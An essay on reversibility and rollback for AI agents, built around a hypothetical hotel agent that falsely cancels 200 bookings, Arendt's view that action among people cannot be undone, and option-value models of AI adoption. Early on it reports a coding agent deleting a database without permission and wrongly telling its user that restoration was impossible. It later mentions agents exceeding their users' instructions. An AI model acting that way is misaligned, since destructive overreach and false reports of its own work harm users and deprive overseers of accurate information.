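# Reversibility and Rollback Requirements for AI Systems That Act Among People

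## What it means to undo an action taken by an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to change something outside its own conversation, such as a file, an account or a message to someone. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake may have reached a bank, a shared record or a stranger's inbox before anyone checks. Under reversibility requirements, the people who build and run agents must keep some means of stopping them, undoing their actions or remedying the results. Much of the vocabulary comes from databases, where "undo" has an exact meaning, but the word becomes less exact once other people have reacted to what the agent did.

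### A booking error

In a hypothetical case, a hotel uses an agent to manage its reservations. At nine one morning, the agent misreads a notice about building repairs. Within a minute, it writes to 200 customers to say their bookings are cancelled, marks those bookings as cancelled in the database, and refunds the money. At noon, a receptionist hears from a puzzled caller and realises what has happened. The detection lag, the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone able to respond, is three hours.

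The database looks like the easy part to undo. If the hotel keeps a copy from before nine, a technician can set the 200 entries back to "confirmed". Companies have recovered from more serious damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a database without permission. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* says the data was restored from checkpoints, which are saved states that engineers can return a system to. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible.

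The refunds are harder to undo because the money is now in accounts the hotel does not control. The hotel can ask each customer to pay again, perhaps with a discount for the trouble. If everyone pays, the hotel's books will balance, but some customers will have spent the money, and someone will have to chase them. A manager at the data-security company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a firm are more difficult to undo.

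The hotel can also send a correction to the messages, which settles nearly everything for a customer who has not yet opened the first email. But suppose that by noon 40 customers have booked elsewhere, some at nonrefundable rates, and a few have cancelled the trip and told their relatives. The hotel can offer to pay for the second room, but it cannot return these customers to where they were at nine o'clock, with one booking and no reason to doubt it. It also has no control over the relatives who have since made other plans.

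### Restoration, compensation and irreversible action

Restoration means returning the affected state to exactly what it was before the action, as when a technician restores an entry in a booking table. Compensation is a further action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state, such as a second payment, a correction notice, or a hotel's offer to pay for a room elsewhere. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or acceptably compensate for the effects with the means available.

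Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, put similar distinctions into algebra. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here "id" stands for the identity, the operation that changes nothing. The paper's example is creating a file and then deleting it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring the world to a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions, as when someone cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation is impractical. The paper concludes that no improvement in an agent's planning can remove the consequences of an action the agent has already taken. The proof is very short because the definitions already contain the conclusion, but it corrects a natural hope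 that a cleverer agent will be able to undo its mistakes. A cleverer agent may make fewer mistakes, but it has no better means of unsending an email.

These definitions depend heavily on the words "acceptably" and "available." Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup, so the label depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Acceptability is harder to judge. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both labels fit in the hotel's case, because a correction is enough for a customer who had not yet acted on the cancellation but not for one who had already paid for a second room.

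Any rule that relies on compensation must also specify whose acceptance counts. In the algebra above, whether compensation is acceptable depends on the instructions of the agent's user. The 200 customers are third parties, people affected by an agent who neither operate it nor chose to use it, and the definition doesn't require anyone to ask them. A hotel could therefore correctly describe its agent's actions as compensable under that definition even if 40 people found the compensation insulting.

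### Three meanings of rollback

Rollback is any procedure that returns an agent, a record or a deployed model to an earlier state. Restoring each of these is a separate operation, and a company that advertises rollback may mean any of the three.

The simplest form of rollback is resetting the agent's memory. Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the state of the world. An operator can always restore the epistemic state to an earlier point because it is only data. After such a reset, the hotel's agent has no record of the messages it sent that morning, but 200 customers have still received them. The reset can even do harm, because an agent restored to its state at 8:59, with the same notice to act on, may send the messages again.

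Reverting records in the world means restoring the earlier contents of a database, a file or a setting. Lemkin recovered his data this way, and Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that does the same. According to IT Brew, the feature takes snapshots of environments that the company's product already monitors and uses them to reverse an agent's unwanted changes. It can't reverse changes outside those environments, so it may be able to restore the hotel's booking table but can't remove messages from customers' inboxes.

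The developer can replace a deployed model with an earlier version, usually for every customer at once. This changes how agents built on that model behave from then on, but it doesn't undo anything they have already done. It therefore comes too late for the hotel's 200 customers, though it may help next week's guests. If the fault lay in an ambiguous repair notice, the older model might well misread it too.

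### Conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint of 17 November from Two Much Labs in Singapore, propose three requirements that an action must meet before anyone may call it exactly restorable:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without needing another person to step in.
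3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The list is useful because people tend to check the record and forget the other items. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log can show exactly what a record used to contain without giving anyone the power to restore it. The hotel, for example, knows to the cent what it refunded and to whom, but it still needs 200 people to return the money.

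The cancellation messages were sent to be read, and once someone outside the system has read them, they cannot be fully undone. Deleting them from the server removes the text but not the reader's knowledge of it. The same holds for a published post, an offer to a supplier or a complaint to an employer. Most actions an agent takes among people, as opposed to among files, succeed only if an outsider notices them.

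Prompt detection matters because people generally don't wait before responding to an agent's action, and they have no reason to tell its operator what they have done. A customer who books elsewhere at ten does not inform the first hotel. Her booking may take the last room at the second hotel, which then turns away somebody who has never heard of the agent. Other people act on each response, so the effects accumulate the longer detection takes. By noon the first hotel could not list all the effects, let alone reverse them.

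Even returning the booking table to its earlier contents can wrong people who relied on the later ones. While the 200 bookings were marked as cancelled, the hotel's website offered the rooms for sale. Suppose new guests booked twelve of them. If the technician restores the nine o'clock copy of the whole database, he erases those twelve reservations. If he changes back only the 200 entries, two guests have a rightful claim to each of the twelve rooms. Waghmare and Sufi saw the first problem in small controlled tests, where restoring a saved file erased a later change by someone else.

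The rule about outside observers is a test for exact restoration, and an action that fails it may still be open to compensation. The rule can seem too strict when little is lost, as when a customer sees a wrong booking status for a minute and does nothing. Waghmare and Sufi go further by treating any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. That seems right for a leaked medical record but excessive for a cancellation notice that the hotel corrects within a minute. The rule is also hard to apply, because an operator can check for a backup and check its own permissions but can rarely prove that nobody outside saw the change. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their classifying software cannot establish this either, and they leave that responsibility with whoever deploys the agent.

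### What agents may now do

Agents now routinely have permission to act in these ways. In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, sell a car and book travel. Paul (2026), in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, pointed out that errors could affect people on the receiving end as well as users. OpenAI's agents can use a stored card to complete a purchase the user has approved, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*, and the company plans to let users approve some purchases in advance. The same article reports that Muse has over 10 million users, though DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents.

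The best evidence for the wider trend comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads do not measure how often agents called the tools, and most of the activity was in software development.

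United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) announced limits on customers' personal agents, citing unintended purchases and account changes among the reasons. The Romanian news site HotNews.ro's *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos* reports that Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have also started to restrict agents' access to customer accounts. Some agents seemed to go beyond their users' instructions, and a bank cannot easily tell whether a customer asked for a transaction or the agent misunderstood, so it may not know which payments to reverse.

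### The weak and the strong requirement

The weak form of the requirement is to keep a way to undo an action wherever doing so is easy. The hotel should copy the booking table before an agent edits it, and it could hold outgoing messages for half an hour so that somebody has a chance to notice 200 cancellations in the queue. Zhai and colleagues similarly recommend building a way to cancel into tools and arranging tasks so that the irreversible steps come late. There seems to be little reason to object in principle. The disagreements are about cost and about who pays when an action turns out to be impossible to undo.

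The strongest form of the requirement prohibits deploying an agent where the effects of its actions can be neither reversed nor acceptably compensated for. This rule is appealing because it protects third parties. A hotel that uses an agent chose to do so and gets the savings, but a customer who loses her holiday because of the agent never agreed to its use.

How much the strong form would forbid depends on how one counts. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. It also found that 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard and that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures suggest that a ban would block few actions, but Claude made the ratings, the sample covers one provider, and nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, where backups are ordinary practice.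 The irreversible share is likely to be higher for agents that deal with customers all day. A ban would also stop a personal agent from doing most of what people want it for, because it could never send, book or pay without a sure way to undo the action.

A milder version prohibits only individual actions and leaves the system in use. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that, by default, an agent should never take an irreversible action without a person's authorisation. This adds a check before the action but no way to undo it afterwards, since a message is just as hard to recall if a manager approved it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives have conceded that people who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex.

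Anyone who defends the strong form also has to explain why it should bind agents but not receptionists, who send emails every working day that nobody can recall. The most plausible answer is that agents act faster and take more actions. A receptionist telephoning 200 customers with false news would probably stop when someone objected, perhaps by the fourth call, whereas the agent had finished before the first customer replied. If so, limiting an agent's pace or starting with a few customers removes part of the reason for a ban, except for actions where a single error is too much, such as sending one patient's medical record to a stranger.

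## Arendt's argument that action among people cannot be undone

The hotel could repair its booking table but could not return 40 customers to where they had been at nine o'clock. The political theorist Hannah Arendt offered a general explanation of this difference in *The Human Condition* (1958). She distinguished making things from acting among people and argued that only making can be undone. She had citizens and statesmen in mind and said little about computers, so it is not obvious how much of her argument applies to a booking agent.

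### Making and acting

Arendt divides the active life into labour, work and action. Labour serves the needs of the body and never finishes, because people get hungry again. Work, which she also calls fabrication, adds lasting objects to the world. A carpenter starts with an idea of a table and finishes when the table is built. If the table wobbles, he can break it up, since "every thing produced by human hands can be destroyed by them." He needs nobody's agreement to build or destroy it.

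Action, in Arendt's sense, is what people do directly with one another, largely through speech. She points out that Greek and Latin each had two verbs for acting, one for beginning an enterprise and one for carrying it through, which was done by the many who joined in. Anyone who acts therefore depends from the start on people with purposes of their own.

The contrast is slightly too neat, because a carpenter can break up a table he has made but can't bring back the tree. Software fits the description better than carpentry, since an engineer with a copy of a file can delete the altered version and restore the original exactly.

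### Why a deed has no natural end

Every deed or word enters what Arendt calls the web of human relationships, which already exists and is full of other people's conflicting intentions. Those people can begin things themselves, so their responses are new actions as well as effects of the old one, and each response reaches others who can respond in turn. The process is never complete the way a finished table is, and nobody stands outside it with the power to undo it.

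The false email gave one of the hotel's customers a reason to book elsewhere, but she made the decision, and the hotel cannot undo it. Arendt uses "irreversible" to mean only that nobody can restore the earlier state. Even if the hotel compensated every customer to their satisfaction with refunds and apologies, its action would still be irreversible.

Arendt treats unpredictability as a separate problem. She thinks laws and boundaries give some protection against the spread of consequences, but none against surprise. Better calculation would not help either. If the only difficulty were working out what follows from an act, she remarks, a computer could foretell the future. She thinks the meaning of a deed comes from the story that follows it, which a historian understands better than the participants.

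This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Hotels forecast cancellations fairly well, at least in aggregate, and a capable agent might estimate how many of the 200 customers would rebook by noon. But the claim about irreversibility doesn't depend on this part, because an expected response is just as hard to take back as an unexpected one.

### Forgiveness and promises

Arendt finds two remedies, both of which are things people do with one another. Forgiveness is the remedy for irreversibility. Without it, she writes, a single deed would hold us for ever, like the sorcerer's apprentice who lacks the words to break the spell. She describes forgiving as a way to undo the deeds of the past, although she has just said that nobody can undo a deed. A footnote on the Greek of the Gospels resolves the apparent contradiction by explaining that the verb translated as "forgive" first meant to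 dismiss or release. A customer who forgives the hotel has still paid for a second room, but she gives up her grievance and any further retaliation.

Forgiveness therefore does not restore what was lost or compensate for it. Unlike revenge, which predictably continues the chain of reactions, forgiveness cannot be predicted, Arendt argues, because the person who forgives starts something new.

For Arendt, action is unpredictable because people cannot guarantee today who they will be tomorrow, and because nobody can foretell what an act will lead to among equals who can all act. Her remedy is the promise, which creates "islands of security" in that uncertainty. She insists that these islands stay limited, because promises lose their power to bind when people use them to map out the whole future.

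Arendt argues that neither forgiveness nor promising works in private. We forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it, and nobody can forgive himself because nobody sees himself as the distinct person others see. When someone makes a promise only to himself, nobody else can confirm that the person keeping it is the person who made it.

She also limits forgiveness to everyday trespasses by people who did not know what they were doing, and excludes crime and willed evil. In her reading of the Gospels, the trespasser also has to change his mind and turn back. Punishment is the alternative to forgiveness, since it too can bring a matter to an end. She adds that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish, and that the worst offences can be neither forgiven nor punished.

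### Whether an AI system acts

Some philosophers would say the argument doesn't apply to a booking agent, because by Arendt's definition the agent doesn't act at all. Her text gives them some support. She held that a deed needs words in which the doer shows who he is, and that without such words there would only be "performing robots." AI agents now produce words, so the dispute is over whether anybody reveals himself in them.

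Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, argues that nobody acts, in Arendt's sense, when a language model produces output. Whatever looks new in the output follows from the model's training data and program, so the model never begins anything. It calculates a position but cannot come to share one with other people. Many users also run the same model at once, and each draws out a different profile. Ohly concludes that the model differs from itself but not from anyone else, and so has no self to set apart from others.

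The point about many profiles is the most persuasive, since a receptionist has nothing comparable. The point about causes is weaker. A determinist would say that upbringing and circumstance produced the receptionist's words too, and Ohly's answer, that a child is already an individual before her surroundings shape her, is more an assertion of the difference than a proof of it. *Forgiveness and the Problem of Irreversibility*, an essay on a philosophy blog, raises the opposite objection, that Arendt's account makes freedom indistinguishable from randomness. If that is right, a model that picks its words partly by chance comes close to being free in Arendt's sense.

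Others reach the same doubt without relying on Arendt. Philosophers usually explain an action by the beliefs, desires and reasons of whoever performs it, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that AI agents are not known to have such mental states. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) leaves the matter more open, arguing that membership of a political community depends partly on who does the recognising, so it is partly up to us whether an AI system takes part in one.

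Nearly all of this can be true without making the effects of the agent's email reversible. In Arendt's argument, the irreversibility comes from the people who respond, and they respond in the same way whether a manager or an agent wrote the email. If lightning had destroyed the hotel's server and customers had looked for other rooms, nobody could have undone those decisions either. Arendt similarly argues that modern science starts processes in nature that nobody can reverse. Ohly also accepts that a language model can occupy the space in which people act, even though it cannot act there itself. The people who decided to let the agent write to customers did act in the full sense.

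This reply has a limit, because the irreversibility Arendt describes begins when a person learns of the change and acts on it. If a second hotel's software had answered the first hotel's software and no person had yet noticed, two companies with good backups could restore both systems.

*Time Without Death* (2026) makes the opposite case most directly, arguing that machines lack irreversibility by default because engineers can save their state and roll it back. The paper adds that a new model is not a newcomer in Arendt's sense, since it starts from what its predecessor had accumulated. Both claims concern the machine's own state, and resetting that state does not recall emails the machine has sent. Arendt thought that whoever acts also suffers the consequences, and a human manager would at least have to live through the aftermath. If an operator can reset an agent, other people are left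 to suffer all the consequences, which seems a reason for more care.

### The objection that all human action is irreversible

Irreversibility alone is not enough reason to forbid the agent's messages, because it would also rule out a receptionist's messages and most of social life. Arendt rejects the advice of thinkers, above all the Stoics, who concluded from the burden of irreversible deeds that a wise person should stay out of human affairs. She argues that they mistakenly equated freedom with sovereignty, meaning complete mastery of oneself and one's actions, which nobody who lives among other people can have. Anyone who wants to treat agents more strictly than receptionists therefore needs a further reason.

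Mackowitz, in *Repair, Excess and Restart*, also doubts the premise. He writes that irreversibility looks like the exception because reversal is so ordinary. People tidy rooms, recover from illness and make peace after a fight. But his examples differ, because tidying a room more or less restores it and needs no one's consent, while making peace needs the other party, and both will remember the fight. Making peace is thus close to forgiveness, which Mackowitz later discusses as a repair of broken trust.

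Most small wrongs come to nothing, though, and Arendt's standpoint may hide this. Calvet de Magalhães (2005), in *The Frailty of Action*, reports that in 1972 Arendt named the main flaw of *The Human Condition*: she had looked at the active life from the viewpoint of contemplation. A historian can trace a deed's consequences indefinitely, but a manager deciding whether to send an email needs to know whether anyone will still care next week.

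Scale is the most common reason for treating AI agents differently from people. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems could join in fair social cooperation, observes that a system with roughly human abilities might easily split into sub-agents and exist in numbers limited only by available computing power. Scale makes no difference to Arendt's account of action, since she thought that even the smallest act in the narrowest circumstances could have boundless results, but it does affect her remedies. Forgiveness is personal, so 200 false cancellations call for something like 200 separate acts of forgiveness, and an agent can create grievances faster than any manager can telephone the people affected. But a receptionist with a mailing list could do the same damage just as quickly. The argument from scale therefore supports limits on how many people any sender, AI or human,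 can reach at once.

Identical errors are more specific to AI. Suppose a town's three hotels each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of wrongly cancelling their bookings on a given day. If three receptionists err independently, all three hotels fail together on one day in a million (0.01³). If the hotels use the same model and the same kind of notice confuses it, they could fail together on as many as one day in a hundred. Both cases average 0.03 failures a day, but with the shared model, customers could be left with no other hotel to go to much more often. Real hotels would give their agents different instructions and data, so the true figure would lie between these two.

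This reply also fits Arendt's reasoning better than the reply based on scale. She holds that human affairs depend on plurality, the presence of many people who are equal but distinct. Three receptionists who read the same notice may disagree about it, and one of them may ring the others. Three copies of a model are less distinct from one another, so they are less likely to respond to the notice differently.

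The remaining reply is that an agent's error has no doer who could make a promise or be forgiven. Ohly compares a self-service checkout with a cashier. Both take the payment, but the customer and cashier also recognise each other as free persons, apart from the payment. A customer who gets a false cancellation from an agent misses that recognition when she might want it. The agent can write that it is sorry and that this won't happen again, but after a reset it has no memory of writing this, and the hotel may be running another model next month.

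Companies, however, make promises and apologise through staff who soon leave. A customer can forgive a hotel manager, or accept the hotel's promise, without caring who or what wrote the email. The lack of a human actor therefore matters mainly when no person or firm takes responsibility for the machine, or when each can blame another. Smuha (2022), in *The human condition in an algorithmized world*, draws on Arendt and other Jewish thinkers to warn that AI systems can undermine people's sense of accountability. For example, a manager might tell a caller that "the system" cancelled her room. Arendt lists the frustrations of action as irreversibility, unpredictability and the anonymity of its authors, but she offers forgiveness and promising as answers to only the first two.

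AI systems might one day make promises of their own. *Artificial Persons* argues that such systems can cooperate on fair terms, because they could have the two moral powers that the philosopher John Rawls required of citizens, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. But it doubts that they would have the usual reasons to cooperate. People accept shared rules partly because they are vulnerable and need scarce things from one another, and a system that lives on electricity and can copy itself may not be in that position. If it isn't, a customer could rely on its promise less than on the hotel's.

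### Rollback as a kind of making

Arendt might well have distrusted the idea of a rollback requirement. In section 31 she describes a long tradition, beginning with Plato, of escaping the hazards of action by treating human affairs as something to manufacture. Plato's ruler knows what to do, and his subjects carry out his orders without needing to know. The philosopher-king shapes his city after a model, as a sculptor shapes a statue. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), which applies Arendt to autobiographies written by language models, describes this as replacing action, which depends on other people, with the more controllable logic of making. Arendt concedes that such schemes may be mild and may even work, but she objects that they keep order by shutting people out of their common affairs.

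An AI agent, as vendors advertise it, is very nearly the servant Plato's ruler needed, because it executes orders and has no aims of its own. With a rollback button, the operator seems to control the whole business from beginning to end. But he loses that control once the emails arrive, and what he does next can make matters worse. Arendt warns that people who act as if they were making things will also undo their deeds as makers do, by destruction. The hotel would do this on a small scale if it restored its whole database. That would erase the new guests' reservations as if they were errors, though those guests did nothing wrong.

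The conditions for exact restoration also support Arendt's argument. Waghmare and Sufi require that there be no outside observers. An operator can guarantee this only by keeping people away from the agent's work until it is too late for them to object, or by preventing the work from taking effect. That suits a draft or a rehearsal, but an agent that met the condition in everything it did would, like the carpenter alone with his table, never deal with anybody.

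So the objection succeeds against any demand that an operator roll back what other people have done in response. It does not apply to restoring files, permissions and model versions, because these are made things, which Arendt holds that their makers may destroy or replace. Records are also useful in a way she would recognise, since she thought that deeds and words leave nothing behind unless poets, historians and monument-builders preserve them. A log of what the agent sent, to whom and on whose instruction lets the customers know whom to complain to, although it does not reverse what happened.

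### Bans, limits and promises

Arendt's argument does not support a general ban on agents that act irreversibly, because she refused to recommend abstention even to people who knew they could never take back a deed. She did think it very dangerous to start irreversible processes in nature, where neither remedy works because no one can forgive or keep a promise. That reasoning makes it easier to defend a narrower ban on running an agent among people unless an identifiable person or firm answers for it. She also counted moderation, the habit of keeping within bounds, among the chief political virtues, which gives some support to limits such as a cap on how many customers an agent may write to in an hour. A cap would contain the damage from an error but would not make the next one easier to foresee.

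Arendt's argument most strongly supports promises made in advance. Before its agent writes to anyone, the hotel could tell customers that a named manager will answer complaints within the hour, and that the hotel will pay for a second room if it cancelled the first by mistake. These promises are limited enough for the hotel to keep, and customers can tell whether it has kept them. A vendor's assurance that everything its agent does is reversible is the kind of promise Arendt thought self-defeating, because it is meant to cover the whole future.

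No rule can require forgiveness or rely on it, because only the people who were wronged can forgive, and they may refuse. Forgiveness also suits an agent's errors less well than a receptionist's slip. For Arendt, people can be forgiven because they did not know what they were doing and have since changed their minds. If a hotel has tested its agent and found one false cancellation in every thousand messages, it knows that some customers will suffer, though not which ones. If it keeps using the agent anyway, it has less claim to forgiveness and a stronger duty to pay for the repair.

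A wrong breakfast order and a leaked medical record are both irreversible in Arendt's sense. Her argument gives no way to rank them, so it doesn't help decide which messages the agent should be allowed to send. Whoever sets the agent's permissions also needs to estimate how likely each error is and how much harm it would do.

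## The value of being able to withdraw a decision

Suppose the hotel's manager has estimated how often her agent will make mistakes and what each will cost. If she decides whether to launch the agent by comparing only its expected gains with its expected losses, she leaves out option value, which is the value of being able to change a decision after learning more. This omission biases the comparison towards launching when the decision is hard to reverse and she will know more next month than she knows today.

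The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. A government that preserves a valley can still build there later, but it cannot get the valley back after building, so later information about the valley's worth is useful only if the government has waited. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a planner should subtract something from the net benefits of development to account for losing the chance to use that information. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same result in the same year, and economists still use his term for it, the irreversibility effect.

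The penalty on irreversible decisions applies even to a planner who is indifferent to risk. It does depend on the chance to learn, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the planner's ignorance.

### A launch over two periods

In a simple example, a system could run for two periods. With probability 0.8 it is sound and yields +10 a period, and with probability 0.2 it is harmful and yields −30 a period. Nobody knows at the start which it is, and a gain next period counts as much as a gain now. On average, a period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

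| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch irrevocably | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges anyway | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, but the truth emerges only through use | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Launch, and withdraw if harmful | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Try on 1% of users, whose harm persists | 0.02 | 7.94 | 7.96 |

An operator who launches irrevocably gets an average of 2 in each of the two periods. An operator who waits gets nothing in the first period. If he learns in the meantime whether the system is sound, perhaps from a laboratory, he launches in the second period only if it is, which gives him 10 with probability 0.8. If he could learn this only by using the system, waiting has taught him nothing, and he faces the original gamble with one period left.

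An operator who can withdraw the system gets 2 in the first period, learns whether the system is sound, and continues only if it is, which adds 8. In the 1% trial, the first period is worth a hundredth of 2, or 0.02. If the system is sound, it then goes to everyone and adds 8. If it is harmful, nobody else receives it, but the participants continue to suffer a hundredth of the full harm, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

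A manager who ignored the prospect of learning would compare 4 for launching now with 2 for launching later, and she would launch. If the truth will emerge anyway, she has undervalued waiting by 6, which Arrow and Fisher would subtract from the value of an irrevocable launch. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes this quasi-option value from the option value used in investment theory. The investment version would be 4 here, the difference between the 8 from waiting and the 4 from a launch that must happen now or never. Both favour waiting, but "option value" may refer to either, so readers should check which one a writer means.

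The power to withdraw a launch is also worth 6, the difference between 10 and 4, because it avoids a second period of −30 with probability 0.2. But withdrawal is rarely free. If it costs *c*, and the operator incurs that cost only when the system proves harmful, the launch is worth 10 − 0.2*c*. If the operator would learn whether the system is harmful even without using it, waiting is better than launching once *c* exceeds 10. If the operator can learn this only through use, the best alternative is the trial, which is better than launching once *c* exceeds 10.2. At a cost of 30, withdrawing is as bad as another harmful period, so the launch is worth 4, the same as if it were irrevocable. A vendor's claim that customers can withdraw its agent at any time is therefore of little use unless the vendor also states what withdrawal would cost.

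Greater uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of how firms adopt AI, proves that spreading the possible outcomes further apart around the same average raises the value of both waiting and running a pilot, but does not change the value of immediate deployment. Uncertainty can therefore justify an early pilot, contrary to the common view that it simply slows adoption. In the example, suppose a sound system yields +20 and a harmful one −70. The average is still 2 and an irrevocable launch is still worth 4, but waiting to learn whether the system is sound is now worth 16.

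The irreversibility effect holds for all-or-nothing choices like this one, but it can fail when someone chooses how much to do and the benefits are not proportional to the amount. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, with an exception where people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

The example also obscures the fact that withdrawing the system does not help third parties it has already harmed. The withdrawable launch has the highest expected value, 10, but one time in five it ends in a loss of 30. Waiting until the truth is known has an expected value of 8 and never ends in a loss. A hotel might reasonably choose the launch if it alone bore the loss, but its customers could reasonably prefer that it wait.

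### Models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors that have switched may then be unable to go back. The authors' example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that pupils learn less. A planner who cares about the whole economy should switch a sector when

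α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

Here *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, α is how well the new technology suits the sector, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which equals the value of returning to the old technology minus the value of continuing with the new one while suffering its damage δ.

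If η were zero, the right side would be zero and the planner would switch as soon as the new technology was better. Irreversibility is therefore the only reason to delay in this model, and a reliable way to reverse the switch would justify faster adoption.

As years pass without a disaster, μ, the estimated probability that one will happen, falls and the planner switches more sectors to the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, arriving after 20 years on average if it comes, and assume that half the sectors could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging and because a few years' delay takes away less of the benefits' total discounted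 value. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, however, faster growth speeds adoption up. These times are illustrations rather than forecasts, since Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk to allow for lesser harms.

Private firms would adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. In the two-period example, the harmful system's −30 might consist of a gain of 10 for the hotel and damage of 40. If the hotel bears a fifth of that damage, it earns 2 a period even from a harmful agent. It will launch at once and have no reason to withdraw the agent after learning that it is harmful, so the public gains little from the hotel's ability to withdraw it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector. Where those are impractical, they suggest banning the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm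 until the risk has fallen far enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only by using the system. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of adoption in the first period.

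Under learning by doing, if the planner can reverse adoption, Gans recommends launching fully and at once, even for some planners who expect a loss in the first period. If the chance of harm in the example rises to 30%, each period is worth −2 on average, so an irrevocable launch is worth −4. A launch the operator can withdraw is worth −2 in the first period and 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the second, for a total of 5, because the operator learns from the first period whether the system is harmful and withdraws it if so. A withdrawable launch is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 40%, and an irrevocable launch only if it is below 25%.

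If adoption is irreversible, a planner who would otherwise have launched fully should hold back somewhat, and one who would have launched nothing may do better to launch a little, if what he learns could lead him to expand. In Gans's model, lab learning never speeds adoption, and it slows adoption by an optimist who cannot reverse it.

The value of waiting in the example depends on the same assumption. If a laboratory has probability *q* of finding the harm during the first period, waiting is worth 2 + 6*q*, which beats an irrevocable launch only if *q* is above one third. Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore partly about how good laboratories are at finding harms, an empirical question whose answer will differ from one harm to another. A test with invented repair notices could reveal that the hotel's agent misreads them, but it would be much less likely to reveal what 200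 real customers do after a false cancellation. Gans argues more generally that laboratories can identify direct effects but not what happens once people have adjusted their behaviour.

How much a small trial reveals matters just as much. The 1% trial was worth 7.96 because it revealed the truth for certain. If information rises only in proportion to use, as Gans assumes, the trial would have only a 1% chance of revealing a harmful system. Its value would fall to about 2.08, barely more than that of waiting without learning anything. The best irreversible first step would then be a release to two thirds of users, worth about 4.67. That trial is surprisingly large, and its size follows from Gans's assumption. Some errors would show up much sooner than the assumption implies. If an agent mishandles every notice about building repairs, a single hotel will find out in a week.

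*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) falls between these two. It sets the chance of learning from a trial of μ₁ users equal to (μ₁/κ) raised to the power α, where κ is the number of users needed to learn for certain and α is below one, so the earliest participants add the most to that chance. If α is one half, a trial on 1% of κ users has a 10% chance of producing information, ten times the chance under Gans's rule. As α approaches zero, even a tiny trial is almost sure to be informative, as in the example.

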